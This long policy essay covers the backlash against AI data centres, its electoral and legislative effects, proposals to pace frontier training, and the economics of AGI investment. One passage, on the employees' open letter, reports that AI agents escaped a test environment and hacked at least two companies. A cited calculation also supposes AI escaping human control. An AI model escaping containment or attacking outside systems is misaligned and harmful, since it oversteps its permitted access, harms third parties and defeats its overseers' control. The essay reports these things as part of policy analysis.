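Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre that draws about 230 megawatts around the clock adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing grid can serve it, the charge falls to 8.3 cents, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves $167. If the utility instead has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power plants, and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents and the household pays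 $167 more. If the additional cost is $200 million a year, the household's bill stays the same. Whether a data centre raises bills depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for the expansion.

Data centres can also raise the price of capacity that households already use. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available at times of peak demand. Every plant in an area normally receives the same price. In most of the region, that price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024, and it rose to $269.92 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, including ones that were only forecast. For a household that adds 2.5 kilowatts to peak demand, the yearly cost would rise from about $26 to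 $246 if its supplier passed on the full price.

Studies of past prices are more favourable to data centres. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster, which is consistent with more customers sharing the fixed costs. But companies prefer to build where power is cheap and plentiful, which could explain some of the pattern, and the data end before the jump in PJM's prices. In December 2024, Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

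Data centres were therefore probably not the main reason electricity prices rose nationally before 2025. In the PJM region, however, they have clearly raised bills since then. Even a moderate rise hurts many households. In an October 2025 poll of 1,289 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 36% called their electricity bill a major source of stress.

### Blocked projects and who counts them

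The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, which also sells detailed reports on the opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months, roughly as many as in all of 2025. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A second organisation, Relae, counts only cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's third-quarter figures.

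| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | blocked or delayed |
| Second | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | blocked or delayed |
| Third | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | cancelled |

Relae uses a stricter definition, so the table does not show a steady decline. By its count, cancellations rose to 16 from seven in the third quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

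All these totals are rough. The sums are announced investments, some of which might never have gone ahead anyway. A developer can also take a refused project to another county, and a delayed one may still open. But the totals leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 groups opposing data centres in 49 states, about twice as many as at the end of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums (temporary bans) in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (the largest kind), and Cleveland paused new stand-alone centres.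 Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a shift towards such rules, which governments adopt before anyone has proposed a particular project.

The data centre industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of the power of the largest existing site, and five others banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects. Hardly any industry loses such a large share of votes, but the results overstate the opposition somewhat, since such measures tend to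 reach the ballot where people are already angry, and several of those in Illinois were only advisory.

### The Netherlands and Ireland

Similar conflicts began in Europe before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the AI boom that followed. In 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, approved a plan by Meta for what would have been the country's largest data centre. Opponents objected to its use of farmland and renewable electricity. In February 2022 the Dutch government froze permits for hyperscale data centres for nine months. Parties that opposed the project then did well in the town's March election, and Meta dropped its plan that summer.

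In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, compared with 5% in 2015. The grid operator had by then effectively stopped connecting new ones around Dublin because it feared shortages. In December 2025 the regulator allowed connections again, on condition that large new data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand. Both countries restricted data centres because of land and electricity, before many people had begun to worry about AI. American communities might well have restricted them too, even if companies had needed them for video streaming instead of AI.

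### Strikes and violence

Strikes over AI have been rare, and the most successful one set terms for its use. About 11,500 Hollywood film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, mainly over pay and staffing but also over AI. Because the studios still needed them, the writers were able to win an agreement that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it.

Unions are divided over data centres. Construction unions often support them because their members do the building work. But according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), teachers' and professors' unions helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that tries to make accepting AI industry money a liability for politicians.

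Some opposition has been violent. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Such attacks are serious, but the opposition works almost entirely through petitions, public hearings and votes.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

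Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that AI had stood out as "a newly prominent issue". Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that many people blamed on data centres.

Data centres were an especially prominent election issue in states that have many of them. Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost almost $3.3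 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Abigail Spanberger had used a milder version of this message to win Virginia's governorship in 2025. She linked high utility bills to the demand that data centres pay their "fair share" (GZERO Media, *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*).

The AI industry and its critics also spent heavily on the election. Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which Gage cites, had recorded $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) by 6 November. Supporters of stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that and opponents $27.9 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that another tracker found $79 million across 68 seats. But much of the money on both sides came from people and companies in the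 AI business. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm helped launch Leading the Future, each gave $25 million to the group, which wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state rules. Anthropic gave a total of $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, won. Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

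Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Party affiliation seems to have mattered more than AI policy, however. Public First backed candidates of both parties because of their views on AI, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Gage makes a similar point about two other groups. All eleven of their targets lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

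### Did AI decide votes?

Commentators disagree about whether AI affected the midterm results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not seem to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) disagrees, because a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) also argues that the backlash affected the result.

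The exit polls are weaker evidence than they look, because a voter can call many issues major, and someone who disliked data centres may have planned to vote for the Democrats anyway. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports another poll, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. But Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, wants candidates to campaign on such issues, and an advantage on one issue does not show how many people changed their vote. If data centres had decided many votes, there would probably be clear swings where companies have built them, but the effect in rural counties was mixed, according to a Daily Yonder analysis listed alongside McLaren's article.

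AI may also have influenced votes indirectly. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. This is plausible but hard to test. AI probably won the Democrats some votes in places with unpopular projects, but they would very likely have won Congress without it.

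Investors still took the result seriously, and technology shares fell on fears that construction would slow. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told clients to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data-centre capacity.

### How the industry has responded

The companies have mainly offered to pay more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. That month the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating their power, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed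 a similar pledge at the White House in March.

Some states now require data centres to pay for infrastructure. Data Center Watch reports that South Dakota passed two laws in March that make large data centres cover these costs. In Ohio, regulators approved a tariff in 2025 for new data centres that want more than 25 megawatts from the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, these centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the requests had evidently been speculative, and households could have ended up paying for power lines that nobody needed.

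A binding tariff protects households better than a pledge, but a company that pays for its own power line still raises the price of capacity for everyone unless it also brings new power plants into service. Paying the bill also does not reduce noise or save farmland.

Anthropic's prospectus also discusses the wider dangers of AI, and nearly a third of its 335 pages are about risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that widespread AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and thereby erode trust and harm society. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) adds that the filing lists job displacement too, and objects that Anthropic treats such harms only as possible costs to itself. However,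 the normal purpose of a prospectus is to describe risks to the company. The warnings show that Anthropic considers two of the public's main complaints, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, relevant to its shareholders, but not how likely it thinks a public backlash is, because companies have a legal reason to mention every danger they can think of.

### Jobs, local costs or distrust?

Local costs probably explain most of the opposition that has stopped projects. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the ballot results to electricity costs, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. The Dutch and Irish cases also suggest that such concerns can stop a data centre even when AI is not an issue.

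Distrust of rich companies seems to be the second most important cause, and it makes the local costs harder to accept. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". Relae also names companies' lack of openness as a recurring complaint. People who believe a company is hiding something are unlikely to trust its promise to pay for the grid.

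Fear for jobs is the most widespread worry but has led to the least action. One reason is that data centres are much easier to organise against than job losses. They are easy to see, their burdens fall on one place, and neighbours can organise at a public hearing where local officials can reject the project. An accountant who fears being replaced by AI has no such hearing to attend. Some people who fear for their jobs may be voting against data centres because that is the only vote on AI they are offered, but no poll has measured how many.

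AI has not yet displaced many workers, so the opposition of 2026 is a poor test of the claim that AGI will meet resistance if it threatens employment. If AI does displace many workers, they will find hundreds of groups that already know how to delay a data centre. Those workers will also be harder to satisfy than today's opponents, because a company can cover a town's grid costs far more easily than it can replace its residents' salaries.

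## Could political opposition limit the largest training runs?

Local campaigns have stopped dozens of data centres but no known training run, because developers can usually build somewhere else. Opponents could limit the largest runs only by restricting something that developers can't easily replace. A run needs capital, chips, a site with electricity, and no law against it, and different people control each of these.

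| What politics could restrict | Who decides | How fast it works | Developers' main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and power | councils, voters, state regulators | weeks or months | another town, state or country |
| Capital | investors and lenders, influenced by tax law and regulators | days in markets, a year or more for laws | suppliers' guarantees, their own cash, foreign investors |
| Chips | mainly the US Commerce Department | weeks for export rules | few, such as keeping old chips longer |
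| Training itself | Congress and the president | slow to pass, then immediate | smaller runs, or training abroad |

### Permits and electricity

A council can refuse a permit in a single evening, while Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. A developer that loses a site before construction loses the months it spent on planning and the time it needs to find another site, but not the two years of building, which it would have needed anyway. If it loses the site halfway through construction, it also loses about a year of building.

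A developer that builds in several places loses less. If its compute grows by a steady factor each year, then

delay in years = ln(planned compute ÷ remaining compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. If it planned ten gigawatts and lost one, it would fall about four weeks behind schedule. It would have to lose half its planned capacity to fall six months behind.

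Even a complete halt to construction would take a while to limit training. A one-gigawatt centre costing $8.5 billion a year could finish a $400 million run, roughly the largest known, in 17 days. A run ten times as expensive would take less than six months. The developer would have to take that capacity away from experiments and customers, but it would not need a new building.

Companies can also cross borders. When xAI needed more electricity for Colossus 2 in Memphis, it put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi. OpenAI is helping to develop a large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, although American chips can go there only with the US government's permission.

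Statewide bans are harder to avoid. Goldman Sachs expected moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned US expansion. If the moratoriums stopped that share for a year and none of the chips went elsewhere, the world's AI compute would grow about 2.1-fold instead of 2.6-fold, a delay of roughly three months.

A national ban would do much more. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards, so developers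 could not simply build abroad. President Trump takes the opposite view, and in 2025 he ordered federal agencies to make public land available for data centres.

### Capital

Investors can react to politics within a day, as they did when technology shares fell after the midterms. But higher borrowing costs alone would be unlikely to stop a training run. An extra percentage point of interest on a $38 billion data centre costs $380 million a year, or about 4% of its total yearly cost. If a regulator withheld power from a finished centre and left it idle for six months, the owner would lose about $3.8 billion in capital costs, about ten times the extra interest for a year.

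Legislators could go further by ending tax exemptions, and regulators could make banks and insurers hold more capital against loans to data centres. Google and Meta could still pay for a great deal with advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside money, so political pressure on capital might leave the largest runs to the richest companies.

### Chips

Developers would find it hardest to avoid a restriction on chips. Nearly all the best AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, and a developer that moved to another country would still need the same suppliers. The Commerce Department can also restrict chips quickly. In October 2022 it cut China off from advanced chips without a vote in Congress, and parts of the order took effect within days.

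That power covers only exports, however. Rationing the chips that American companies buy at home would almost certainly require a new law, and the main chip bills in Congress are meant to hold back China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three of these bills that Amodei supports.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most restrictive current proposal in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, set out these terms:

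- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has clear rules.
- The agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and oversees the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Individuals who break the law face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face a "corporate death penalty".
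- The United States seeks international agreements and uses export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the name suggests. It includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could easily gain such abilities. AGI would clearly qualify, so the bill would ban what the largest training budgets are meant to produce. A court might also have to decide whether existing models qualify, since they already match people at many tasks.

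### What the employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

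The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). This was more limited than the call for a slowdown that many reports described, and the signatories proposed no threshold, date or penalty. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that frontier AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

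### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress, and on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five parts of the law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

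- Developers assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
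- Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

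The wait would restrict one use of a model but not the size of the training run. If a company produced a much better model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the newest one out of capability research for half to three-quarters of that time. The company could keep using the previous model for research, and the wait itself would not stop it from selling the new one.

The expected delay is therefore modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of a 60- to 90-day wait that applies to every model improvement from January 2027. With that wait, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians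 of very wide distributions.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If AI takes six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Six of Amodei's longer waits would gain 12 to 18 months. The result is much larger than Lifland's because the calculation assumes that research stops during each wait.

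The fifth part could affect training budgets much more, because it lets the government stop a run. But there is no agreed way to measure whether safety has kept up, and Lifland expects people to dispute the judgements. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that developers use for AI research, which would limit spending directly.

### Support in the industry and in Washington

Other leading developers support limits in principle. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on the day Amodei's plan appeared, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. These statements do not amount to support for all of Amodei's plan, and Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei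 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Developers have a reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players who would all gain from slowing down together but would each lose by slowing down alone. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. A U.S. law could bind all the American companies at the same time, but not the foreign ones.

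The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

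### What Congress and the president could do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress can still attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, and committees can subpoena documents that developers have kept from the public.

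A law on testing and audits looks more likely than a limit on training. Developers say they want such a law, and the September accord already commits six of them to audits. But the parties would have to settle whether federal rules override state ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, while Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

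The president can do some things alone. In 2023 Joe Biden used emergency powers over industry to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. But after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model could find long-hidden security flaws, Trump's administration took on what Axios calls an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". A president who wanted to slow training could therefore begin within weeks, but the next president could undo the policy just as fast. A binding cap on training seems unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless a serious accident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans.

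### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, charged that Amodei's November plan amounted to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his main argument: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that smaller companies with many custom models could not absorb them.

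The economics behind this is sound. A rule that applied to everyone would protect the leaders, because compliance would take a smaller share of their revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion and 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and it would ruin a startup that earns $10 million.

The existing state laws avoid most of this problem. California and New York apply their main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois has a similar law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the terms.

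| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

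None of these laws limits the size of a training run. They also add little to the cost of entering the frontier market, since a newcomer needs a training system worth $35 billion or more. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds protect them in practice. For example, a large customer or supplier might demand the same paperwork from them that the laws require of bigger companies.

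Sacks has a better case against thresholds based on compute. In October he criticised a draft bill that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and said Anthropic had written it. He warned that it would eventually cover far smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the chip prices used earlier for Grok 4, a run of that size costs about $22 million. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, it will cost about $3 million in five years. Legislators could fix this by adding a revenue threshold or updating the compute limit. An earlier Anthropic proposal included a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on what models can do, according to The Decoder.

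Critics on the left are more worried about who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The waiting period would apply first to whoever has the best model, so it would not freeze everyone's position, as a leading company might like. Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to request. The power to block training is more open to abuse, since a company with allies in the agency could get its own run approved and a rival's delayed.

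Sacks's alternative is product liability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts would make developers pay for harm their products cause. This would spare small companies most of the paperwork, but a court can award damages only after the harm has occurred, and a developer could not cover the damages from a catastrophe.

### The comparison with nuclear power

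Civil nuclear power is the best-known case in which opposition and rising costs reinforced each other. Objections and new safety rules delayed construction while utilities paid interest on unfinished reactors. At 10% annual interest, a five-year delay adds 61% to the money already spent. Higher costs raised electricity bills, which gave more people a reason to object.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme example. Its owner expected in the 1960s to spend less than $100 million and ended up spending nearly $6 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner finished the reactor but never ran it commercially.

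Opposition only partly explains the decline in American reactor construction. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that costs other than equipment and materials, such as engineering and supervision, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and poor productivity on site each accounted for some of this. France, where the central government had firm control, built more than 50 reactors despite large protests.

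Data centres could enter a similar spiral, because they can also raise household bills and so create new opponents. But they take about two years to build, whereas many American reactors took more than ten, so less interest accrues during construction. A company can also move its chips to another site, which it can't do with a half-built reactor. Utilities that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal instead, but AI developers have no substitute for compute. And as long as demand for AI keeps growing quickly, developers can afford to outbid other users for sites and power. If demand stalled, as it did for electricity in the 1970s, local opposition would become a much greater threat.

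A reactor also needed a federal licence, so opponents could challenge every project in one place. The United States has no equivalent for training runs. Amodei's plan would create something close to one, and opponents of AI would probably learn to use it.

### Would limits hand the lead to China?

According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the delay of three and a half to five months that Lifland expects before AI automates white-collar work would use up 30% to 80% of that lead, and a pause of several years would use up all of it.

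Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal their methods. This is true of developers that rely on distillation, but an American slowdown would not stop China's own research. A better reply is that China is short of chips, so the United States can accept some delay as long as export controls hold. That supports a wait of 60 to 90 days, but not a long pause by one country.

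Supporters of a long pause mostly accept this point. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause soon and negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements. Whether China would agree is uncertain, though Amodei notes that the two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026.

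### Could developers train in secret?

A rule that covered only products on sale would encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use. Amodei's plan would avoid this by covering internal training and placing evaluators on site. A secret project outside the companies would be harder to find, but using a gigawatt of electricity is difficult to hide. Epoch AI already tracks large data centres with satellite images.

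Smaller runs would be harder to limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year and chips keep improving, matching a $400 million run will cost about $2 million two years later. To prevent a certain ability, a government would have to keep lowering its limit until it was inspecting ordinary companies and universities. Supporters of limits can answer that a pause would also slow this fall in cost, because researchers need large experiments to find better methods. But the cost would still fall, so a limit on training would delay AGI without permanently preventing it.

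## Could the benefits of AGI justify the spending?

The loss from delaying AGI by a year depends on how much AGI would change what people produce and how long they live. It would be large if AGI added trillions of dollars a year to world output or cured common diseases. Whether enormous training budgets make sense depends on estimates of these same effects, and also on whose gains count. The social return on an investment is the gain to everyone, while the private return is the part its investors keep, so AGI could have a very high social return and still bankrupt the companies that paid for it.

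### What proponents expect

In May 2024 Sam Altman told a Stanford audience that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned "500 million a year or 5 billion or 50 billion a year", because AGI was "totally worth it". His conditions were that OpenAI stay on course to create far more value for society than it spent and find a way to pay its bills (transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024). Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) argues that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before, so investment can keep growing exponentially. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had already predicted that a single training cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by 2030 and use more than a fifth of current US electricity production.

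Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most detailed account of the benefits. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that achieves 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often long after they first became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. If a shortage of talent is the main limit on progress, AI could remove it.

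Amodei accepts that experiments would still take time and doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. The argument also benefits from hindsight. CRISPR now looks like an obvious missed opportunity, but researchers neglected many other ideas that would have led nowhere, and even a brilliant AI would have to test many of them.

### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

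Investors need their money back, plus a return that compensates them for the risk. If equipment costs P, lasts n years and has to return r a year, it must earn

yearly income = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Equipment that costs $1 trillion and lasts five years must earn $264 billion a year to return 10%, which is roughly a quarter of one per cent of world output. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of data centres, which cost another $24 billion a year to operate. These figures exclude researchers' pay.

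That is for a single investment. If the industry invests $1 trillion every year, it will be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and will need to earn about $1.3 trillion a year. The five big cloud companies' capital expenditure from 2024 to 2026 totals about $1.43 trillion. If all of it had gone into AI equipment with a five-year life, that equipment would have to earn $378 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in August 2026 was 28% of that. The comparison is too harsh, because buildings last longer than chips, some of the spending serves other purposes, and the cloud companies also earn money from their own AI products. But revenue still has to grow a lot to repay what the companies have already spent.

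### How much of the gain investors keep

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the gains from innovation since the Second World War. Most of the rest went to customers. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain, and competition then erodes their profits by 20% a year. If the gain to society is permanent, then in simplified form

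share kept = initial share × d ÷ (d + yearly erosion)

Here d is the yearly discount on future gains, after allowing for economic growth. If d is 9%, the share is 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.2%.

If AI companies also kept 2.2%, the technology would have to create $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output, to give them the $264 billion. Other research implies a larger share. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, describes a study in which each dollar invested in innovation produced $4 to $20 in social benefits. An innovator who just breaks even keeps 5% to 25% of those benefits.

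| Share of the gain that investors keep | Yearly gain needed to repay $1 trillion invested once | Yearly gain needed if the industry invests $1 trillion every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $12 trillion | $60 trillion |
| 5% | $5.3 trillion | $26 trillion |
| 25% | $1.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

The requirement in the top row is probably too high. Nordhaus counted only profits above an ordinary return on capital, and a data centre that serves customers can earn an ordinary return, as a power station does. If half the equipment did, only the other half, used for research and training, would depend on the innovators' share, and the $12 trillion would fall to $6 trillion. The 2.2% is also a rough figure. Econlib (2004) advised against treating it as exact, though it found the figure unsurprising because all corporate profits come to only 10% or 15% of GDP.

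AI developers might keep a larger share at first, because few companies can offer the best models. But their rivals catch up much faster than in most industries. If a developer initially kept 30% of the gain and competition eroded its profits by 50% a year, it would keep about 4.6% of the total gain under the formula.

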